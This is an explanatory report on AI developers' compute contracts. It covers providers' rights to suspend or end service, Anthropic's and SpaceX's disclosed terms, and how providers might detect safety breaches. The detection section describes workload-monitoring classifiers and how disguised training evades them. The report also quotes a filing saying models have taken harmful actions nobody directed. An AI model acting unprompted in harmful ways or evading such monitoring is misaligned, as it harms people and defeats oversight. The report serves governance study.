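# Whether cloud compute providers can be required to keep serving an AI developer, and how exit rights shape enforcement

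## What does a cloud provider supply, and what can it withdraw?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence mostly rent their compute, the processing capacity (largely specialised AI chips in data centres) on which they train their models and run them for customers. The compute provider may be a large general cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or a specialist that rents out little besides AI chips. Nobody can build or operate a large model without compute, so a provider that withholds it could in principle stop a developer that breaks safety rules. How far a provider may withhold compute, and whether anyone can require it to keep supplying it, depends on contract, a few areas of regulation, and each side's exit rights, meaning its rights to end or leave the supply relationship.

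Suppose a developer rents a cluster of chips for five years under a contract that requires it to finish an agreed set of safety tests before releasing a new model to the public. It releases the model with the tests half done. When the provider finds out, it announces that it will switch off the cluster in ten days. The developer asks a court for an interim injunction, an order to keep the chips running until a trial settles who was right, and argues that without the cluster it will have no business left by then. The provider answers that it should not have to supply machines to a company that broke a promise about safety. Courts have heard few such disputes involving frontier developers (those that build the most capable models), so much of the law has to come from disputes over other kinds of supply.

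The closest thing to a real example dates from May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to let the AI developer Anthropic use the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then claimed on X that his company could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models did anything harmful to humanity. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the press release contained no such condition, and Euronews (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed that the contract did. Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on software and AI, remarked that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm. If the contract doesn't contain the condition, Musk's post did not create a right to reclaim the compute. SpaceX might still get its machines back another way, but explaining why requires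 separating several things that "reclaim" can mean.

### What the developer rents

*GPUaaS*, a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes "GPU as a service" arrangements that differ in how much the provider manages (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip). In the ordinary infrastructure service, the provider manages the hardware and the customer controls its applications, data and security. In "bare metal" arrangements, at the far end of the range, the provider reserves high-performance machines for a single customer.

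In practice, a frontier developer can obtain compute in several ways. It can draw on shared cloud capacity as needed, reserve a cluster for exclusive use of a fixed quantity of chips over a set term, take a whole data centre, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, or lease the chips themselves. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) lists Anthropic's five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom alongside its cloud contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan named Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute inside them.

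Leasing equipment gives an AI developer some independence, because a lessee normally has a right to possess the equipment and a cloud customer does not. But a leased chip is of little use if the operator of the building that houses it locks the lessee out. Leasing may also increase the number of companies able to stop the work: the lessor, the site operator and perhaps the power supplier. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The capacity will therefore be on other companies' balance sheets for years.

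### Training, serving and stored weights

When a provider shuts off a cluster, the developer's loss depends on what it was using the cluster for. Training, the long computation that produces a model from data, needs closely synchronized chips in one place. If the provider shuts off the cluster partway through a training run, the developer can resume from the last saved copy only after finding another suitable cluster. The developer mainly loses time, though in a competitive field speed may be most of what it was paying for.

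Serving, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests. It does not need chips to be as tightly synchronised as training does. Colossus 1's mixture of chip generations made it a poor place for SpaceX's own AI division to train, but Tom's Hardware judged the cluster workable for Anthropic's inference. A developer can therefore spread serving over many sites and lose one without losing the whole service. But if the service does halt, customers notice at once and it fails every business that has built on it, whereas a halted training run disappoints the research staff.

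A developer can also move the pain around. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware, and about two thirds or more on training, research and internal use. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". So if a provider withdrew a cluster that was serving an offending model, the developer might keep that model online by taking chips from research. This cuts both ways for the opening case. It weakens the developer's plea that it faces ruin, and it also means that a single provider among several may be unable to aim its sanction at the conduct it objects to. (The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, and Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so the room for such shuffling is limited.)

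A cloud provider may also store a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model together with the code that runs them. Weights take up little space by data-centre standards, and a prudent developer keeps copies in more than one place. If the provider withdraws its compute, a developer with copies elsewhere can restart the model on someone else's chips. A developer whose only copy is with that provider could lose years of work if the provider deletes it or blocks access.

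Providers also supply security. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what providers could do for AI regulation, lists protecting model weights from theft among a provider's main functions. A provider that withdrew hastily to enforce a safety term could undermine safety by leaving valuable weights on machines that nobody is properly guarding.

### The ways supply can end

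| What the provider does | What becomes of the contract | What the provider normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses new capacity | Existing supply continues | No reason, unless it has promised the capacity or the law imposes a duty to supply, an obligation to serve a customer it would rather refuse |
| Throttles: slows the service or caps its use | Stays in force | A term that allows the reduction |
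| Suspends: stops service for a time | Stays in force | A ground in the contract, such as a breach of the acceptable use policy, the provider's rules on what customers may do |
| Terminates for cause | Ends | A sufficiently serious breach, often with a cure period first, in which the customer may put things right |
| Terminates for convenience | Ends when the notice runs out | A clause that permits it, and notice; no reason |
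| Declines to renew | Ends on its agreed date | Nothing, unless the customer holds an option to extend |

Refusal of new capacity is perhaps the easiest item in the table to underrate. Anthropic attributes its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a refusal today may not affect the developer for a year or more, when its next model needs machines that it could not order. Nobody would call the refusal a sanction at the time, and it is hard to tell from ordinary business, because the provider may be worried about safety or may want the chips for itself. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, the document it filed before offering shares to the public, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its competitors as well as its suppliers and could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reports.

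Suspension differs legally from termination because the customer keeps its contract and could, in principle, regain service. But a suspension that lasts for months can have much the same effect in practice, because by then the developer will have had to move to another provider or close.

Termination for cause and termination for convenience differ most in what the provider has to prove. A provider that terminates for cause must show a breach, and a developer with good lawyers will dispute whether the breach happened, how serious it was and whether the developer had a chance to fix it. SpaceX could also terminate for convenience, which requires only notice. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease that either side could afterwards cancel on 90 days' notice. The reason he gave for wanting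 a short lease was purely commercial, that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became scarce. A provider with that clause doesn't have to allege harm to humanity, let alone prove it. The condition in Musk's post would matter only if SpaceX wanted to leave during the initial fixed period or with less than 90 days' notice.

### Three kinds of breach

When people say a developer "broke its safety terms", they may mean it broke the provider's terms, its own published safety commitments, or public law. The provider's rights are quite different in each case.

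The provider's own terms are the straightforward case, because the developer agreed to them and the contract sets out what follows from a breach. But a developer's users misbehave too. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentary on the revised prospectus, notes Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue over nine months came from customers that violated its usage policy. If a provider's rules resembled the developer's own and made the developer answerable for everything its users do, there would be some breach on any given day. The parties would then argue over which breaches are bad enough to justify stopping service.

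A developer's published safety commitments describe the tests it will run, the safeguards it will keep and the findings that would make it hold a model back. These commitments may bind the developer morally, but a contract binds the parties only to what they promised each other, and a developer ordinarily addresses its commitments to the public and remains free to revise them. A provider therefore acquires a right only if the parties wrote the commitments into their contract, or if the developer made statements about them during negotiations and the provider can show that it relied on those statements. For example, in posts that Willison reproduces, Musk says that he spent time with senior Anthropic staff, was impressed by their efforts to make their model good for humanity, and was then content to lease. That explains why he signed, but it does not mean that Anthropic promised SpaceX it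 would keep his approval.

If the developer in the opening case had promised to finish the tests only in its published policy, the provider would have no cause to terminate, however blatantly the developer broke that promise. The provider could only terminate for convenience, if it had that right, or wait for the term to expire.

Breach of public law means breach of a statute, a regulation or a licence condition, and a public authority is primarily responsible for enforcement. The provider gains a contractual right if the agreement requires the customer to comply with the law. If the law forbids the supply, the provider has its own duty to stop, whatever its contract says. It can be unclear whether the law forbids the supply. For example, A&O Shearman says that United States export controls generally do not restrict renting out infrastructure, but that official guidance indicates that renting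 it to certain users to train AI models may trigger them.

Heim and colleagues would give providers a larger role in public enforcement. In their scheme, a provider might refuse compute to a developer without a required licence, decline to deploy a non-compliant model, or disable a system that spreads like a computer worm. The provider would be enforcing the standards of an outside regime or its own terms of service. This leaves out public commitments that appear in neither the law nor the contract, which include many of developers' most specific safety undertakings.

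### Who wants the service to continue, and what "required" means

The developer is the obvious claimant, but others may have more at stake. Its customers may have built products on the model, but they have no contract with the compute provider and so usually have no claim against it. Its creditors will want the business to keep operating and earning. A government may rely on the model for its own work, or think that suddenly cutting off service would do more damage than the breach did.

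The provider's own lenders also have an interest in whether it can drop a customer. A company that borrows to buy chips repays the loan from what its customers have promised to pay, and A&O Shearman reports that lenders look closely at the termination rights in those customer contracts. Many of the contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, says that much of Anthropic's committed spending is owed on those terms. A provider that drops such a customer over a safety breach puts its own financing at risk, which probably discourages enforcement even without a court order to keep serving the customer.

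All these people may say that the provider is "required" to keep serving, and they may mean any of three things.

In the strongest sense of "required", a court or public authority can order the provider to keep serving the developer. The order might be an interim injunction or specific performance, which is a final order to carry out the contract instead of paying for having broken it. A provider that disobeys faces penalties for the disobedience itself.

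A weaker meaning is that the provider owes damages if it stops without a right to, which lets it choose to stop and pay. The damages might be prohibitive for a small provider, but a giant that wants the chips for its own models might be willing to pay them. The developer would then receive money instead of the computing capacity it needed.

The weakest obligation is only to give notice, sometimes with a transition period during which service continues so that the customer can move. Any dispute is then about when the provider may leave, not whether it may.

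The claim that a provider "cannot just cut a developer off" is often true in one of these senses and false in the others. In the opening case, the developer is asking for an order requiring the provider to perform. It might fail to get that order and lose its cluster on the tenth day, even if it wins damages for wrongful termination two years later.

### Why moving takes months

The value of a notice period depends on how fast a developer can leave. In frontier training, the model design, training software, compilers and chips are closely tied together, so moving to other hardware takes considerable engineering and may reduce performance. BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, adds that this is also true of inference, though to a lesser degree. The developer must also find free capacity in a market where buyers order a year or more ahead.

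Anthropic is better placed to move than most developers because it already uses several makes of chip and has software that distributes work among them. The company says this software took "years of significant investment to build". Even so, PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off the SpaceX capacity would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, a figure best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Timing is also a problem, because SpaceX could give notice from January 2027 and leave the first of its two agreements by early April, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic has ordered further capacity that depends on other companies' financing, buildings or permits, or that could still be cancelled under termination rights, but it expects to pay for nearly all of this capacity only after September 2027. A developer could probably copy its weights and move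 part of its serving within ninety days, but it is hard to see how it could replace a large training cluster in that time unless it had ordered the replacement long before the notice came.

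## What do compute contracts say about ending service?

A customer that rents a few machines accepts the provider's published terms with a click. Those terms let the provider suspend service almost at once and end it on a month or two's notice. A developer that rents a whole cluster for years negotiates its own contract, which is much harder for the developer to leave. Companies keep most of the text of these contracts secret, so outsiders often can't tell how hard they are for the provider to leave.

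### The published terms

The table covers the standard customer agreements for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure that were in force in 2025. The companies revise these agreements from time to time, so anyone relying on a figure should check it against the current text.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for immediate suspension | Security risk, possible harm to AWS's systems, possible liability for AWS or others, suspected fraud, or a breach of the agreement | Threat to the service or to other customers, suspected intrusion, legal necessity, or breach of certain restrictions on use; for other breaches of the acceptable use policy the customer first gets 24 hours to correct them | Material breach, with prior notice where that is reasonable |
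| Cure period before termination | 30 days, but none where AWS already has a right to suspend | 30 days | 30 days |
| Provider's notice for convenience | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days, though subscriptions already bought run to their end |
| Access to data afterwards | 30 days if the customer has paid its bills; no such promise if AWS terminated for cause | A recovery period of up to 30 days, then deletion | 90 days to extract data |
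| Liability cap | About 12 months' fees | About 12 months' fees | About 12 months' fees |

The thirty-day cure period in the second row delays termination, but the provider can suspend service in the meantime, so a customer may lose access to its machines while it is still fixing the breach. AWS's customers have even less protection, because AWS can terminate immediately on any ground that allows it to suspend.

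The listed grounds mostly concern the safety of the provider's own systems, its legal exposure and misuse of the service. A developer that skips its own tests before releasing a model has not obviously done any of those things. But in the opening case the developer promised the tests in the contract itself, so AWS-style terms would allow suspension for breaking that promise, and the ten days' warning would be more than the provider owed. (Whether a court would read the clause so literally is a separate matter.)

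The row on data matters most to a developer whose only copy of its weights is stored with the provider. The AWS terms promise customers thirty days' access to their data after the contract ends, except when AWS ended it because of the customer's breach. AWS might still let the developer retrieve its weights in that case.

Companies that mainly rent out AI chips tend to sell capacity in larger blocks and for longer terms. In its October report to investors, SpaceX describes its cloud contracts as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). That notice period is three times as long as the one in the standard AWS and Google terms.

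### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the fullest public account of a frontier developer's compute contracts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had declared the registration effective that day. Investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement, so its figures are more trustworthy than those in a press release.

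Anthropic's minimum spending commitments changed as its IPO filing was drafted and amended. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be*, a Reuters report on a confidential September draft, lists minimums of $111.1 billion at Google, $110 billion at Amazon and $31.4 billion at Microsoft. By the October filing, Google's minimum had risen to $114.5 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion. An amendment of 2 November raised Google's again, to $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Amazon's did not change. The table uses the November figures for these three suppliers and the October terms reported by Tom's Hardware for the rest, with the terms most important for enforcement in the last column.

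| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can leave | How the supplier can leave, as far as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Google's uncured material breach | Not reported |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon's uncured material breach | Not reported |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | Microsoft's uncured material breach; also any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered | Not reported |
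| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion in rent over five-year leases | Default | Default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 | The same |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Uncured material breach, or missed targets for delivery or availability | Not reported |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Lambda's uncured material breach or missed delivery milestones; $34.9 billion of it also if Lambda fails to secure a site in time | The same $34.9 billion, if it fails to secure the site in time |
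| AMD (hardware supply) | Expected to exceed $20 billion | AMD's uncured material breach | Not reported |

A material breach is a serious breach, and it is uncured if it hasn't been fixed when the cure period ends. AMD makes AI chips, and Nscale and Lambda specialize in providing them.

Adding these sums up can mislead because they are different kinds of commitment. The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums, while SpaceX's is a maximum that Anthropic will reach only if both agreements run their full length. Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. By mid-November the total for long-term purchases and leases was $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements that have no fixed dollar amount.

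### How take-or-pay works

The minimums at Google and Amazon work through what the contracts call a true-up, which means that Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than it promised. For example, if it used only $90 billion of Amazon's services over the whole term, it would owe Amazon another $20 billion under the terms Mint describes. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, adds that some adjustments and exceptions apply.

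Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer can stop using the machines but must still pay for the capacity it committed to. Anthropic could move its work off Amazon's chips whenever it found somewhere better, but it would still owe Amazon the money. A developer that left because it disliked a provider's new safety demands would also have to keep paying, unless it could show that the demands amounted to a material breach by the provider.

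The supplier has to deliver capacity before it can collect payment. Microsoft's agreement explicitly lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that never arrive, and Sean notes that Microsoft had already warned investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late. So even the contract that looks most secure gives the customer a way out if the supplier's deliveries are delayed.

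Anthropic's own customers are far freer to leave. Kahn reports that much of the company's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, though Anthropic has been trying to move large customers into fixed multi-year deals. According to Sean, Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, against about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit before the share sale. Anthropic can cover a bad year, but if a provider suspended service and drove Anthropic's customers away, revenue would stop quickly while most of its bills from other suppliers would still be due.

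### If Anthropic is the one in breach

Public accounts of the filing describe in some detail when Anthropic may cancel, but none of those by Reuters, Tom's Hardware, Zinner or Sean reports what Google, Amazon or Microsoft may do if Anthropic breaks the contract. A provider's rights after a breach matter most for enforcing a safety term.

In the September draft, Anthropic wrote that its Microsoft commitment "is non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach", but this probably covers only Anthropic's right to cancel. The sentence comes from a passage that explains to investors how much Anthropic must pay and when it could stop paying. Read literally, it would also stop Microsoft from ending the agreement however badly Anthropic behaved, which is hard to believe. Anthropic's description of the Broadcom leases supports the narrower reading, because it specifies that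 neither party may cancel except on default. Anthropic could have used the same words for the Microsoft agreement if it had meant to describe both sides.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its cloud contracts, which would show when a provider may end service. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits attached to the October filing, which include a chip lease, a credit agreement and two office leases, but no cloud service contract. Investors therefore can't look up the terms on which Google may switch off its chips. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file, including prices and targets, under a rule that allows a company to withhold information that is confidential and not material.

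The negotiated contracts may therefore incorporate each provider's ordinary acceptable use policy, which may give the provider suspension rights like those in the standard terms. Or the parties may have agreed on a long cure period and a narrow list of grounds, which a customer spending this much would presumably ask for. It is also unclear whether the providers kept a right to terminate for convenience. Anthropic signed a three-year deal with SpaceX that either side can leave on ninety days' notice, but a developer seems to have little reason to promise a ten-year minimum to a supplier that could leave on thirty.

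It is also not known whether Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments during a suspension. By Sean's arithmetic, Amazon's minimum is about $11 billion a year, or $30 million a day. If Amazon suspended service for sixty days because of a breach by Anthropic, about $1.8 billion of the minimum would correspond to that period. A contract could excuse Anthropic from paying that amount, or it could require Anthropic to pay for machines it was forbidden to use, which would in effect fine it for each day of suspension.

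The liability cap is also undisclosed. The standard cap of about twelve months' fees would limit damages for wrongly cutting off Anthropic to roughly $11 billion, based on an average year under the Amazon agreement. That is a large sum, but probably less than Anthropic would lose in a year without a main supplier.

Anthropic warns investors, in a passage quoted by Reuters, that its business could suffer if a third party's compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". This shows that the company considers such an event possible, but it doesn't show what the contracts permit, because a risk warning covers both lawful and unlawful conduct.

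### Pressure short of switching off the chips

The published financing papers show other ways a supplier can respond to trouble. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for leased chips. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest if issued in ordinary conditions and 13% if issued in what the agreement calls a Breach Period. On $1 billion of notes, the difference is $40 million in the first year, and it compounds because the interest is added to the debt. The parties therefore agreed on higher interest for some kinds of trouble, as well as a right to leave on default.

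Amazon and Google also control financing that Anthropic may want. According to Zinner, Amazon would provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. If Amazon stopped supplying compute, Anthropic might miss those milestones and lose the financing too. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, with conditions tied to Anthropic's revenue and to certain third-party compute agreements.

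The cloud companies also sell Anthropic's models. Customers can buy access through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company collects the payment, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came this way in the first half of 2026. When $6.2 billion of old loans mature, Amazon can also choose to recover them by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. It isn't public whether a breach of a compute contract would let a provider stop selling the models or hold back the proceeds. If so, a provider could badly hurt a developer while still supplying it with compute.

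### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale to Anthropic's. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specializes in AI chips, disclosed in its March 2025 share prospectus that OpenAI had committed to spend up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. Further orders that year raised the total to about $22.4 billion. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The figure usually given for Oracle, $300 billion over about five years, comes from September 2025 press reports. The parties may have amended any of these deals since. CoreWeave described most of its business as take-or-pay, which suggests that OpenAI, too, would find it expensive to leave early. But we can't tell from the contract totals whether CoreWeave, Oracle or Microsoft could leave if OpenAI broke a safety term.

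### SpaceX and Anthropic, with dates

The agreements between SpaceX and Anthropic are the best-documented example of a provider with a clear right to end service, and their terms changed within six months.

Willison (2026) quotes the terms in SpaceX's draft prospectus of 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity increased, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. The quoted passage had no fixed initial period. On 28 May, Musk described a 180-day lease. Under SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the right to give 90 days' notice began "after the initial three-month period".

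Musk's figure of 180 days is consistent with the prospectus if it included the notice period, since the prospectus's three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days. If he meant that notice could begin only after 180 days, as some reports said, his account conflicts with the prospectus, which is the better evidence.

SpaceX did not publish the date the three months began. If they began with Anthropic's announcement on 6 May, they ended on 6 August, and notice given that day would have expired on 4 November 2026. SpaceX could already have taken its machines back if the June terms had stayed in force.

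Those terms did not stay in force. Anthropic's October filing describes several agreements with SpaceX's AI company, made and amended between May and October. The monthly payment will rise to about $3.1 billion once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The right to leave on 90 days' notice now begins only after a fixed period, which ends in January 2027 under one agreement and in March 2027 under another.

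The filing gives months but not days, so the earliest end dates are ranges. If a party must wait until the fixed period ends to give notice, the earliest end date is between 1 April and 1 May 2027 for the first agreement and between 30 May and 29 June 2027 for the second. A more aggressive reading would let a party give notice earlier, so that the 90 days end with the fixed period. The first agreement could then have ended in January, but only if a party had given notice by early November, and the second could end in March. Cape Fear Advisors counts the notice from the end of the fixed period, which is the more natural reading of the phrase "Following initial non-cancelable periods".

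By either method, Anthropic gained at least a couple of months of security over the June terms, and probably five or more. Its promised spending on the SpaceX arrangements also rose, from up to $84.5 billion in the September draft to up to $120.5 billion in the October filing. But the later figure assumes that the agreements run into 2029. After the fixed periods, either company can count on roughly 90 days of the remaining spending at any moment, which is about $9.3 billion for both agreements at the full rate.

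### Musk's claim that he could take the compute back

Neither company has published contract text that supports Musk's claim that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The contract descriptions in the two companies' filings, as Cape Fear Advisors and others quote them, include fixed periods and 90 days' notice but no condition about harm.

This doesn't prove that the condition is absent. A summary for investors can omit a clause, and a provider may well have negotiated an acceptable use policy that lets it suspend a customer whose activities injure other people. Musk could have been describing such a clause in grander terms. But Anthropic calls the fixed periods "non-cancelable", which would be odd if SpaceX could end them whenever it judged that a model had harmed humanity. Anthropic also had good reason to mention such a right, since it could lose that much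 compute with little warning. On balance, the published evidence counts against a broad, free-standing right to reclaim the compute, but is compatible with a narrower right to suspend service.

Nobody outside SpaceX and Anthropic can check what Musk said, because only their contract could confirm it and the contract is private. On 29 May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it did not have to file them, because it had made them in the ordinary course of business and did not substantially depend on them. It argued that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. As part of its case for keeping the contract private, it also cited the 90-day termination right, which either party could use "without adverse contractual consequences".

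SpaceX's claim that it did not depend on Anthropic has become harder to accept. A customer SpaceX calls Customer B supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic.

Even if the contract contains Musk's condition as he worded it, the parties would struggle to apply it, and a judge would find little in the phrase to settle a dispute. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI systems that people misuse or that operate with a high degree of autonomy, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. In its first listed risk factor, which Mint quotes, Anthropic concedes that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". SpaceX could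 cite that sentence as an admission that the condition had already been met. Anthropic would answer that harm to someone falls far short of harm to humanity, and that SpaceX signed larger agreements in October, after some of those incidents had become public.

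## How would a provider know that a developer broke safety terms?

In the opening case, the provider learns that the developer released its model with the tests half done. How it learns this matters, because a provider that terminates for cause and cannot prove the breach in court has itself broken the contract. It would owe damages and lose the payments it expected. An honest mistake is normally no defence unless the contract lets the provider act on a reasonable belief, as some suspension clauses do.

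English law is a little more favourable to the provider, because it generally lets a party justify a termination by a breach it discovered only afterwards, for instance in documents the developer had to hand over during the lawsuit. But this may not help if the contract required the provider to give the developer notice of the breach and time to fix it, and few lawyers would advise cutting off service in the hope of finding a breach later.

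### The four roles

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers take on four roles in AI regulation. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would record who rented which machines and how much they used them. As verifiers, they would check that customers' identities and activities match what they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off compute when a customer breaks the rules.

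Record keeping takes little extra effort, because providers already collect much of the data for billing and maintenance, but verification requires someone to analyse the data and use it to test a claim. Heim and colleagues also distinguish verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of evidence from the police, or discover a violation itself and only report it. So a provider can enforce a safety term without detecting the breach itself.

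This arrangement has been compared to banking, where banks identify their customers and ask about suspicious payments. The comparison is useful, but it overstates what a cloud provider can see. A bank can see the payment, while cloud companies design their systems so that their own staff usually can't see what a customer is computing.

### What billing and hardware data show

The most reliable evidence is the bill, which records the type and number of chips and the hours of use. A customer can hardly falsify it. Fist, in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, remarks that a customer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips on a fast network is "probably not hosting a fashion blog". (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls.)

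Heim and colleagues call the next step compute accounting, or estimating how many operations a customer has run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so Fist's 20,000 chips could perform at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A provider could therefore tell from the bill that this customer could have crossed the threshold, but not whether it did. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, the total would be only about 6 × 10^25, and the customer may have divided that among several models.

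A provider can look for signs of a large training run in power consumption, traffic between machines and, in some data centres, how busy each chip is. Such a run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, makes them communicate in regular patterns and exchanges little data with the internet. Researchers can train software, called a classifier, to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite academic classifiers with about 95% accuracy, but warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

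Later experiments have improved on those results. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard chip readings, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine Nvidia chip models, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when an opponent who had studied an earlier version of the classifier disguised training in unfamiliar ways. Disguised training across several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, although the experiments used at most eight at a time.

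Whoever controls the software that reports these readings could falsify them. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider controls that software, but a developer that rents bare machines or leases its own chips may control it instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe to a chip's power supply. They identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that their classifier had not seen. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

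A datacentre operator might be able to detect AI training by metering the building's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that, in simulations, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from a whole facility's power use, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The method detects the regular rhythm in power use when chips train in step, so it would need testing in real facilities, where other equipment also draws power.

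A contract might instead list what the developer may run and let the provider look for anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during declared work and looked for departures from it. The method caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the model was small, and the check could fail without warning if the operator secretly ran training while the inspector was recording the "normal" work.

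All of these methods help a provider tell whether a customer is training a model, which would matter if the developer had promised not to. But frontier developers train openly all the time, and the terms they are likely to break concern what they train on, which tests they run and how their models behave. Heim and colleagues concede that a provider can't currently verify the type of training data, or whether a developer ran a particular evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as developers put more computation into inference.

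"Confidential computing" may eventually help. It runs work inside a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't read. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that customers could use it to prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest. For example, a developer might prove that it ran a specific test on a specific model. But the developer would have to cooperate, and the proof wouldn't show that the test was any good.

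### Evidence for four breaches

| Breach | What the provider would hold | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported large training run | Bills and usage data for its own machines | The regulator, other providers, the developer's staff |
| Skipped safety evaluation | Almost nothing | An auditor, a whistleblower, the developer's own test reports |
| Release of a dangerous model | Signs of large-scale inference, if it hosts the model | Outside testers, a regulator, people the model has harmed, the developer's incident reports |
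| Non-payment | Invoices and payment records | Nobody else, unless the parties dispute the bill |

The provider's data are most useful for detecting an unreported training run, but they may cover only part of it, because a developer can use several providers and each can measure only its own machines. Heim and colleagues want providers to standardise and combine their reports so that a developer can't stay under a threshold by splitting up its work. The provider also has to show that the developer failed to report the run, and the regulator that should have received the report is best placed to confirm that.

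A skipped evaluation is much harder to prove. Evaluating a model mostly means running it on test questions, which looks much like the developer's other inference. Even a flawless classifier wouldn't reveal that one set of questions was missing. The provider would probably rely on documents, such as a published test report that omits an evaluation the contract requires, or on an employee who came forward. A leaked message might justify asking the developer for an explanation, but the provider would need stronger evidence at trial.

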